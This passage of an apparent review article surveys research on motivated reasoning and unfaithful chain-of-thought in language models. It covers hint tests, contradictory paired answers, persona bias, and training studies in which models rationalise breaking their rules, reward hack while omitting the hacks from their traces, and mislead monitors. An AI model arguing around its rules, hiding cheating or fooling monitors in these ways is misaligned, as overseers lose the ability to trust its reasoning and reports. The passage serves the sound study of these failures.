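The traces almost always mentioned the professor, but the Claude judge often did not find that the argument relied on the professor's opinion. The two methods also disagree about which hint models admit least often. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that can be reported as a single number. Rates from studies with different judges should not be compared directly, and the apparent improvement in R1 may not be real.

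### Newer models and less obvious cues

Emmons and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models used simple hints without mentioning them but rarely used hints that took some working out. Dhoot repeated the experiment in 2026 with 11 models from six families. Simple hints gave the answer outright, while a complex one might require the model to turn letters into numbers, add them, and take the remainder after dividing by four. Dhoot used 60 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so if it changed its answer when given a hint, ignorance was unlikely to be the reason.

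Every model followed simple hints without mentioning them more often than it chose the same option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points, and models that followed them generally worked them out in the trace. But OpenAI shows outside users only a summary of its models' reasoning, so the summaries may have left out some of GPT-5.5's mentions of hints.

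This is reassuring for anyone who reads traces to catch elaborate plans, but less so for detecting motivated reasoning, because the beliefs that let an agent finish its task are often short and simple. An agent can conclude "this is only a simulation" without any arithmetic, so even on a difficult task it may not have to write its real reason for that belief in the trace.

Agents also receive cues from outside the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models questions with two defensible sides, including one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue to the user's own leaning appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's email. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material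 from which the model had to infer it.

The researchers then checked whether the traces for answers that matched the user's preference recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when identical text came in the user message, and all recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close that gap.

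In the study's out-of-context judgement, 11 of the models saw only the cue and had to name the preference it implied. All were right more than 80% of the time, so they could usually infer the preference from the cues they failed to mention. But each question had only two sides, so some answers would have matched the preference by chance, with no influence from the cue to mention in their traces.

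### When a silent hint is not a bias

Switching to a hinted answer can be sound reasoning. Suppose a model gives option B a 40% chance and option C a 30% chance, then learns that a professor who is right 80% of the time favours C. If the professor's mistakes fall equally on the other three options, the professor is 12 times as likely to favour C when C is right as when B is right. The odds of C against B rise from 3:4 to 9:1, so the model should switch. If its trace doesn't mention the professor, the trace is incomplete even though the answer is unbiased.

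*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues more broadly that a trace isn't necessarily unfaithful because it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. Many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Larger token budgets raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint, up to 90% in some settings. The study also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning in the trace.

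That last finding affects how we classify the fault. The trace is a rationalization if the hint fixes the answer and the model then writes an argument to fit. If the hint instead biases the argument as the model writes it, the trace does produce the answer, and the fault is in the reasoning. The standard hint test cannot distinguish these cases because it only checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

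### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for conclusion-first reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. They removed pairs in which the same answer could be right both times. A model that answers yes to both questions in a remaining pair, or no to both, must therefore be wrong once, whatever information it has about X and Y.

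In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it answered no on the grounds that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, although it had made the same kind of comparison to answer the first question.

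The dataset had 4,834 such pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. The researchers called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that group of similar questions leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against that lean.

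By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled on 0.04% (two pairs). The lowest rates may not reflect any bias, since the researchers estimate that about 2% of their pairs were still ambiguous after filtering.

An innocent explanation is that word order affects which facts a model recalls. This could account for many of the cases in which a model gave, for example, two different release dates for the same film. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts but the same argument. In about 18%, however, only the argument changed, which faulty recall cannot explain. Probes trained on the models' internal activations could also partly predict the models' bias before the reasoning began.

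The habit does not seem to come only from training models to please people. Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to predict text, was unfaithful on 3.25% of pairs, compared with 2.09% for a related model trained to follow instructions. This fits the imitation account's prediction that bias exists before reinforcement learning, although a habit of answering yes or no is much simpler than making an excuse.

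Arcuschin and colleagues also examined solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem was to find the exponents for which an equation has whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, tried one example for the exponent 2, and it failed. The model then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every exponent from 2 upward. The final answer was correct, but the trace contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as an obviously invalid deduction.

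Here the model rejected a step when it saw the step alone but accepted it while solving the problem. The bad step also completed the solution, so this looks more like a bias toward finishing than any result from the yes-or-no questions. A fair test would need a comparison with an equally bad step that did not help complete the solution. Without that comparison, the result could also mean that the model checks other people's work more carefully than its own.

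### Reasons that the answer does not need

Another approach, used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), is to cut a reasoning trace off after each sentence and ask the model for its answer at that point. If the later sentences do not change the answer, the model probably reached it before writing them.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested what happened when the whole trace was removed. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, at most 20% of answers changed. Answers changed more often when an incorrect trace was inserted instead, and on one task every model changed more than half of its answers. The models mostly did not need a trace to reach their answers, but an incorrect one could still mislead them. This fits the idea that a model's own earlier text can lead it to a wrong answer.

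Some models depend much more than others on the reasoning they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that individual steps were necessary for the answer less than 18% of the time in general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. A low figure doesn't by itself show that the written reasoning is dishonest. Someone who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still honestly explain why, and a good argument may contain more steps than it needs.

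Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's beliefs before it reasoned, using the probabilities it gave to each option when answering directly. They treated a lopsided distribution as a strong belief. This let them look for the belief's influence on both the reasons the model wrote and the answer it drew from them.

Most of the detailed results come from one model, Mistral-7B, on common-sense questions. When its initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter traces, concentrated on explaining its preferred answer, and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. It also tended to keep its first answer, right or wrong. When given another model's reasoning for a different answer, Mistral accepted that answer 83% of the time if its own belief was weak and 51% of the time if it was strong.

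A sound reasoner with a strong expectation would also be harder to persuade, so the second result is weak evidence of bias. The one-sided traces are more suspicious, because a model that writes only the case for its first answer is unlikely to find a mistake in it. The experiments used three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The beliefs were the answers the models already rated as likely, and reaching them was no more useful than reaching other answers.

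Asking questions in a different order can also expose rationalization. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models new information that weakens an earlier conclusion, then asks whether the conclusion still holds and how the information affected it. A model that has just given up the conclusion can easily say the information weakened it without understanding why. When researchers reversed the questions for six models, some became less accurate about the effect, so part of their apparent understanding had come from fitting the second answer to the first. The benchmark's measure of confirmation bias stayed the same or grew in all six, so the original order had not created that bias.

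### Where agreement with the user sets in

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) used resampling to find the sentences where a model commits to a user's mistake. The test used school science exam questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral trials. The model then saw a conversation in which a user shared a personal worry or experience before suggesting a wrong answer.

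For each sentence in the trace, Duszenko restarted the model 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct when restarted before the sentence − share correct when restarted after it

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 was called a "sycophantic anchor". For example, if the model answered correctly in 80% of restarts from before a sentence and 20% of restarts from after it, the sentence's importance was 0.6.

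In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed a grandmother's village, then suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation occur where tectonic plates meet. The expected answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. The model favoured the expected answer until its fifth sentence, where it cited the village as a reason to lean toward the user's suggestion. It favoured the wrong answer from then on.

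In the model that Duszenko studied most closely, anchors were most common 5–15% of the way through the trace. About 41% of them were plausible but false arguments, and another 22% treated the user's suggestion as a requirement for the answer. The prompt alone did not seem to determine whether an anchor would appear. Across four models, probes at the end of the prompt could identify a coming anchor only 55–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the anchor itself, they could identify it 73–78% of the time.

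So the model seems to have leaned weakly toward its answer at first and more strongly as it wrote, much as we would expect from the influence of earlier text. But the commitment was not always final. Duszenko found 1,462 anchors in 509 traces, nearly three per trace, and the chance of a correct answer cannot fall by half that often unless it recovers in between. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might commit earlier, later or not at all.

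### The missing goal

In these experiments, a hint, a user, an earlier belief or a tendency to say yes biases the model's answer. None of the experiments gives the model a goal that it can reach only by believing a particular conclusion. A model can finish a quiz with any answer, so a false argument for option C shows that models can write reasons to fit a conclusion, but not that they favour conclusions that let them continue the task.

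The paired questions come closest to the reversal test because they keep the facts the same and swap which answer they support. An experimenter could add a goal by telling the model to continue with a second job if X is bigger and to stop if it is not, then swapping the two instructions. If the model judged X to be bigger more often when that answer let it continue, a habit of saying yes could not explain the difference, because the question would be the same in both cases.

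The paired-question study also offers a hint of a weaker pressure to give some answer instead of none. On 27% of the questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget said at least once in ten tries that it could not tell. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the share fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no. But when Arcuschin and colleagues explicitly allowed models to answer "N/A", most became only slightly more faithful, so the pressure to answer probably explains little of the contradiction.

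## Human psychology studies repeated on language models

Psychologists who need participants to prefer one conclusion over another often use political topics, because most participants already support a party and some conclusions suit their party better. Several research groups have tested language models with these materials, and their results conflict.

### Motives without an identity

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four American studies published between 2013 and 2016. In each study, people read about policies or technologies, such as an energy law, a tax cut or fracking, and rated their support for them. The original researchers used the text to induce motives. In the energy study, they told some participants they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which moved people toward their party's position.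 To encourage accuracy, they told others they would have to justify their opinion. In the other studies, they described the parties as polarized, stressed that a policy would affect the reader personally, or presented the science as politicized.

Pate and colleagues gave the same texts to ten models, two each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, without asking them to play a particular person. They checked whether the models' support changed across the conditions as people's had. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when a model ranks the conditions exactly as people did, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The 22 comparisons they could make ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three were statistically significant. GPT-4o mini had the highest score, on the energy law, and the lowest, on oil drilling and a bill for young immigrants.

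Another 18 comparisons were impossible because the models left too many questions unanswered. In the energy study, the only prompts Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer were ones that mentioned justifying a party affiliation. Asking five of the models to write out their reasoning produced more answers but did not make the models match people more closely.

These results are a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for people in opinion surveys, but they are much weaker evidence that models lack motives. A prompt that asks a model to justify its party affiliation may have no effect if the model has no party. On fracking and carbon nanotubes, the models expressed support in almost every condition, so any motive would have been hard to detect. Because models were scored on how closely they matched the human pattern, a model with a strong bias that differed from the human one would also have scored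 badly.

### Motives from a persona

Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, where they assigned eight personas, based on attributes such as political affiliation and gender, to eight models. In one task, models with personas were up to 9% worse than those without at telling true news headlines from false ones.

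In the other task, the models evaluated numerical evidence. Political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited their politics. At that rate, a persona that interpreted half of the unwelcome results correctly would do so for 95% of the welcome ones. Both figures are maximums, so many of the effects were smaller.

The gun-control task resembles a human experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes how participants in that experiment see a two-by-two table that suggests the wrong conclusion at first glance. Suppose crime fell in 200 of the 300 cities that banned handguns, and in 90 of the 100 that did not. The larger number makes the ban look successful, but crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban and in 90% of those without. Someone who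 likes the first impression may stop there, while someone who dislikes it has a reason to work out the percentages.

Personas can make models worse at reasoning in general, which is a simpler explanation for the headline result than motive. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a model scored 33% lower on average when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one. The gun-control result is harder to explain that way, because it compares the same personas on welcome and unwelcome evidence. Prior belief doesn't explain it well either, since a persona's opinion of gun laws does not change what a table shows. The comparison is close to a reversal test, but uses an identity instead of a task.

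Dash and colleagues also tried prompts designed to remove these effects, but the prompts largely failed. The models may have followed the instruction to play a partisan over the conflicting instruction to reason impartially, so this failure may not mean that the bias is deep-rooted.

### Advocacy on request

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, assigned professional roles instead. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarized 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, with no role, as a judge, and as a lawyer for each side. Other models then listed the facts and legal arguments in each decision, marked which ones helped a given party, and checked which ones each summary included. The score is simple:

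favourability = share of helpful items included − share of unhelpful items included

Two judges, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek R1, gave the scores from the defendant's point of view in criminal cases.

| Role in the prompt | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Arguments (GPT-4o) | Arguments (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
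| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Defence lawyer | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |

The choice of arguments in the defence summaries favoured the defendant more than in summaries written for the other roles. Their choice of facts favoured the defendant no more than in summaries written with no role. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between combinations of models. Human readers saw a much clearer slant. Three annotators with Swiss legal training judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries, although they read only five criminal cases.

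I think the model was mostly doing what it was instructed to do. The defence lawyer's instructions were to summarize the arguments that would help the client and rebut likely objections, while the prosecutor's were to consider evidence on both sides. A defence summary that followed those instructions had to be one-sided. The summary would be biased if the model also gave it to someone who wanted a neutral account, or if playing the defence lawyer made the model overestimate the client's chances. Cho and colleagues expect models to start inferring a user's role and slanting summaries without being asked, but they did not test this.

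A debate experiment comes closer to measuring whether a role changes a model's own estimates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned ten models to sides in 60 debates and, after every speech, asked each model for a private estimate of its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so sound estimates would average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 73% after opening speeches and 83% after closing ones. When models debated copies of themselves and the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average estimate began at 50% but rose to 57%.

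Nobody had told the models to be confident, so the assignment seems to have affected their judgment as well as their speeches. Part of the rise in confidence may be due to timing, because each model gave its estimate before seeing its opponent's latest speech. The models may also overrate whatever they have just written, regardless of side. Asking them whether the motion was true would be more informative.

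### Acting out a motive and having one

A model told to play a partisan may misread a table because a partisan would, just as an actor playing a fool gives foolish answers on purpose. The model is then acting out a motive. If it had the motive itself, it would misread the table even if nobody had asked it to take a side.

This difference could explain why the studies disagree. A persona gives a model an identity that some conclusions threaten. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* suggests that a norm attached to the identity then steers the chain of thought toward a rationalization. A model without a persona may have no identity to protect. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models playing neutral social media users generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, but partisan personas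 made their endorsements more polarized.

However, one of Pate and colleagues' checks complicates this explanation. When they gave some models detailed profiles, including party and ideology, and repeated the study of fracking and nanotubes, the answers still did not follow the human pattern. But that study induced the motive by casting doubt on the science, so party identity may have mattered little. Repeating the energy study with partisan personas would be a fairer test.

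Models without a persona can also behave as if they had a position to defend. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him, with instructions to ignore the essay. The ratings shifted strongly toward the essay's position, and shifted further when the prompt had said that GPT-4o could choose which essay to write. People similarly tend to change their views to fit what they freely did. Ratings after essays for and against Putin differed by 3.2 standard deviations without the choice and 4.2 with it.

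The researchers call this mimicry and do not claim that GPT-4o feels any discomfort. A critique, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, which suggests that earlier text influences the model in general. Lehr and colleagues answered with new data in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025). The influence of earlier text does not obviously explain why offering the model a choice should matter, but small changes in a prompt can have large and strange effects.

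Models also show a milder bias without being given a persona. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports that when models had chosen an option themselves, they learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from outcomes that were worse. In simpler agents trained for the same kind of task, this asymmetry disappeared when the agents had no control over the choice. The paper suggests that the asymmetry may be a rational way to maximize reward rather than a fault.

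### Models that know the experiment

The original studies are old enough to be in the models' training data, often along with their results. A model might reproduce a famous finding because it recognizes the experiment. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to a study of social conventions among models.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate bias from recognition of the experiment by running classic experiments with and without their names, and with textbook or invented content. In one of them, Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several others had given the same wrong answer. About a third of people went along with the group. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine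 task, but conformed in 83% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. In those trials, it wrote down the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, which looks like acting rather than misreading the evidence.

Llama 3.3 70B rarely conformed, even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also described the model as cooperative and keen on group harmony, it conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook lines but only 4% with invented symbols. This gap is consistent with the model recalling the original experiment. But recall does not explain every bias, since gpt-oss-120B was more sensitive to how a choice was worded when the content was invented.

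Recalling the original human studies should make models resemble people more closely, so recall probably doesn't explain the poor match that Pate and colleagues found. It is a greater concern for the persona study, because descriptions of Kahan's experiment explain which mistakes each side makes, and a model could reproduce them. Using personas with loyalties to an invented policy would reduce this problem.

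### From personas to agents

A model answers a survey or writes a summary in one step, whereas an agent can keep gathering evidence. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave coding agents the data from a study in which 42 human teams had examined whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They prompted each agent with a paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the hundred to report.

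Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The gap between their reported effects was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who favoured immigration and those who opposed it. Shuffling the data to remove any real relationship reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

In the logs, the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and further when the agents chose which result to report. For example, two agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and added controls. Adding controls was reasonable, but the agents applied different standards to the same estimate, much as people do with welcome and unwelcome medical results.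 An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports from this and three similar experiments.

Stated beliefs had a smaller effect in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). Across nearly 5,000 analyses, results differed only modestly between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told it was implausible. Telling agents to look for supporting results mattered much more. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking prompt than under the sceptical one. Much of that difference is obedience, because the confirmation-seeking prompt openly encouraged fishing for a result. Miao and colleagues may have found a larger effect of belief because their agents had a hundred results to choose from.

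Uneven searching is the behaviour most likely to carry over to an agent with a task to finish. The agent could keep checking a clue that would make it stop, but immediately accept one that lets it continue. Each step might look sensible, as most of the statistical reports did. Party loyalty has no obvious counterpart in a coding task, and the sizes of these effects don't show how often an agent would misjudge a rule.

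The sunk-cost effect may not appear in language models either. Bose found no sign of it in gpt-oss-120B, whereas a past investment makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project. But Bose's prompts described the investment in a short story and stated that stopping was more cost-effective, which differs from the situation of an agent forty steps into its own work.

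The survey results from models without personas offer little reassurance about agents, because any answer completes a survey, while an agent's task may depend on a particular one. If an agent damages a real system, the harm to the owner is much the same whether the agent had a motive or was acting one out, but the remedy differs. A developer can delete a persona from the prompt, but that would not remove a habit acquired in training.

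## Training experiments that produce motivated reasoning

Several research groups have created motivated reasoning on purpose. They reward a model for one kind of choice, introduce a rule that forbids that choice, and then read the model's reasoning about the rule.

### Rewarding a choice and then forbidding it

Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll ran the most direct of these experiments in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used reinforcement learning to train five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests, such as helping to rob a bank. Two copies advised on choices between a guaranteed, middling outcome and a gamble, and the researchers rewarded one for recommending the guaranteed outcome and the other for recommending the gamble. The last two advised on choices between a payoff now and a larger one later, with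 one copy rewarded for recommending each option. Each set of questions had about 300, of which the researchers kept around 60 for testing.

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, each with a reasoning trace followed by an answer. Advice scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated how fully the model complied, from 1 to 10. Training then made the best-scoring response more likely and the worst-scoring one less likely, traces included. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward did not favour any way of reasoning. Scores usually reached the maximum within ten rounds.

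At test time, Howe and Carroll added a list of principles, called a "constitution", to each copy's instructions. These principles opposed what the copy had learned. For example, the copy that had learned to recommend the immediate reward was told to favour long-term benefit. As training went on, all five copies followed their constitutions less and less, and they increasingly misread the principles or played them down.

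In one trace, the model was supposed to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit under its constitution, but it recommended the immediate reward. It dismissed the larger, later reward by writing "I may not even need it in a year". The same could be said of almost anything a person would receive in a year, so a model that accepted this reason would never recommend waiting. The model also treated a separate principle about helpfulness as a reason to take the immediate reward. In a trace from the copy trained on harmful requests, the model argued that a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people and lead them to fight racism.

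The models did not see the constitutions during training, so reward cannot have reinforced arguments for getting around them. The theories of reward described earlier explain how excuses could become common by preceding rewarded actions. Here the models learned only a preference, and they made excuses once a rule conflicted with it. A likely explanation is that training had made one answer very probable while the prompt required the model to discuss the principles, and the easiest way to discuss them and still give that answer was to argue that they allow it.

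The prompt may have encouraged this. The four copies that gave advice were prompted to say what they believed the correct response was before working through the principles. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in one pass and had the instruction to satisfy the constitution from the start. That only partly answers the worry, because an answer the model has already written influences what it writes next. Results from a stricter prompt, which simply told the models to follow the constitution, are better evidence. The models complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning still grew, though less smoothly.

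### How reliable the scores are

Howe and Carroll measured motivated reasoning by showing another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the constitution, the question and the trace. Flash-Lite also read a description of warning signs, such as logical jumps and vague statements, and then rated each trace from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). By this measure, motivated reasoning rose steadily in all five settings. They had first tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both refused to score most of the responses to harmful requests.

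One of the two researchers then rated 50 traces, all from a late round of the copy trained to recommend the immediate reward. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, counting scores of 3 and above as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The agreement is high, but it covers only one of the five settings and one human rater.

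Gemini and the human rater could agree and still share a mistake, because both could see which option the trace supported and which one the constitution required. If either tended to call reasoning motivated because it ended in a violation, the score would partly measure rule-breaking. In the results, fully genuine reasoning declines closely in step with obedience, which could happen whether the score reflects motivated reasoning or partly reflects violations. The researchers could check this by giving the judge traces in which a model broke its constitution through an ordinary misunderstanding, to see whether those also scored 4 or 5.

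However, misunderstanding alone cannot explain the main result. A small model might well misread a list of principles, but its mistakes should not consistently favor whatever the researchers had rewarded. The copy trained to prefer gambles and the copy trained to prefer guaranteed outcomes each misread their principles in the direction of their own training. This resembles the reversal test, with a trained preference in place of a task, but it is not quite the full test because the constitutions differed too. A cleaner test would give both copies the same constitution and compare how they interpreted the same principle.

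### Which monitors the reasoning fooled

Howe and Carroll also tested whether the traces could mislead a monitor. They gave an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct the constitution and the final answer, with and without the trace, and asked whether the answer respected the spirit of the constitution. They counted a case as a successful deception if the monitor caught the violation without the trace but approved the same answer with it.

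The number of such cases grew over training in every setting. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the traces misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. The remark about not needing something in a year came from one of those cases, which Gemini scored 1, fully genuine, even after reasoning through it.

Howe and Carroll counted deceptions, and the count for the small monitor could have grown even if the excuses became no more persuasive. The models broke their constitutions more often as training went on, so they had more chances to deceive. Suppose a model violates its constitution in 10 of 60 cases early in training and in 50 of 60 at the end, and its traces fool the monitor in a fifth of the violations each time. The count would rise from 2 to 10 with no change in how convincing the traces were. Dividing the count by the number of violations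 would separate the effect of more persuasive excuses from the effect of more frequent violations.

The monitors also differ in more than size. The small one was the same model that the researchers had trained, so it may have been unusually likely to accept that model's style of argument. Gemini came from another family and reasoned before it answered. Testing a small monitor from another family and a larger Llama would show how much each factor matters.

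Developers often use small monitors because large ones are slow and expensive to run on everything. A common compromise is to have a small monitor escalate suspicious cases to a larger one, but Howe and Carroll point out that a small monitor that accepts an excuse in the trace would not escalate the case. Their experiment suggests a partial remedy, in which the small monitor also judges the answer without the trace and escalates the case whenever the two verdicts differ.

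### When the rules are part of the training

In that experiment, the rules appeared only in the prompt, but developers usually train rules into their models as well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studied what happens when later reinforcement learning rewards a model for breaking rules it has already learned.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two rules served mainly to show whether the training had worked, because the original model had neither preference. The training used synthetic documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the constitution.

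The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. They did the same with the original gpt-oss-20b. After 60 training steps, the share of new mathematical requests to which the original gave harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82%, but it still answered hardly any plain requests. It had learned to break the rule mostly where doing so was rewarded, as we would expect from Baum's incentive argument. The models with a constitution learned more slowly, reaching 60% after 60 steps, but after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the original.

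Their reasoning differed much more than their answers. In the models with a constitution, 92% of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% in gpt-oss-20b. The paper's title comes from a trace in which a model excused a request about a shiv. Another model, asked how to use stolen credit card details without detection, decided that it could comply because there was "no harm to life". Its rule covered serious harm in general, but the model treated it as covering only physical harm.

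Knowing the rule therefore changed the justification more than the behaviour. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model trained to obey the rules it recognises is more likely to deny that a rule applies than to admit that it does and break it anyway. gpt-oss-20b often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem and offered no justification. That is arguably worse for anyone reading the trace, because an argument about a rule at least shows which rule the model may break. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for such arguments during training to catch a model that is learning to break its rules.

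Reminding the models of their constitution, either in the instructions or at the start of the trace, did not bring harmful answers back near the original level. Models argued their way around the harm rule about equally often whether their constitution gave no reason to follow the rules, said that it assigned them, or derived them from American interests. Earlier research had found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest benefit from such explanations.

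In a second experiment, researchers rewarded models for passing coding tasks, which the models could do by cheating. The models with a constitution still learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution in ordinary conversation. On modified versions of real software repair tasks, three Claude models of different sizes, used as monitors, all caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with a constitution than of the cheating by gpt-oss-20b. This seems to be less because of the reasoning traces than because the models with a constitution cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to recognise. On a set of shorter programming problems, the monitors caught most of the cheating by both.

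Khursheed and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Colognese and Ward, who first trained models to have characters that favoured cheating, opposed it or were neutral. When the models with characters that opposed cheating learned to cheat anyway, they showed more motivated reasoning and more often left the cheating out of their traces.

### Coding rewards and omitted cheating

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) comes closer to ordinary task training. It trained two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on coding tasks that offered opportunities for reward hacking. In one version, the prompt described those opportunities and could also forbid the model to use them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking, but all four models still learned to hack. In some traces, the model identified the tricks as reward hacks and then presented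 its use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

That excuse reverses the meaning of the rule. In another version of the study, the models learned about the test environment from synthetic documents, and the prompt did not mention hacking. There, the models omitted hacks from their traces more often than they disguised them. The Qwen models concealed about 30% of their hacks, and Llama and Gemma concealed nearly all of theirs, although nobody had rewarded concealment. A search for bad arguments would miss these omissions, as it would have missed the invented patient-satisfaction scores described earlier.

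### Passing the habit to another model

Developers often train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. It is cheaper than reinforcement learning, and the student can acquire much of the teacher's skill. In a short forum report from November 2026, koghuashvili asked whether the student also learns the teacher's rationalizations.

The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles, which sometimes rationalised its choices. It wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets:

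- dilemmas in which the model could choose either the gamble or the guaranteed option
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that same rule

The original Qwen3.5-9B also answered the same three kinds of prompt. This gave six training sets and six Qwen students, so koghuashvili could compare each student of the gambling teacher with a student of the original model. The gambling teacher's students learned to rationalise breaking the rule, and so did Gemma 4 12B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

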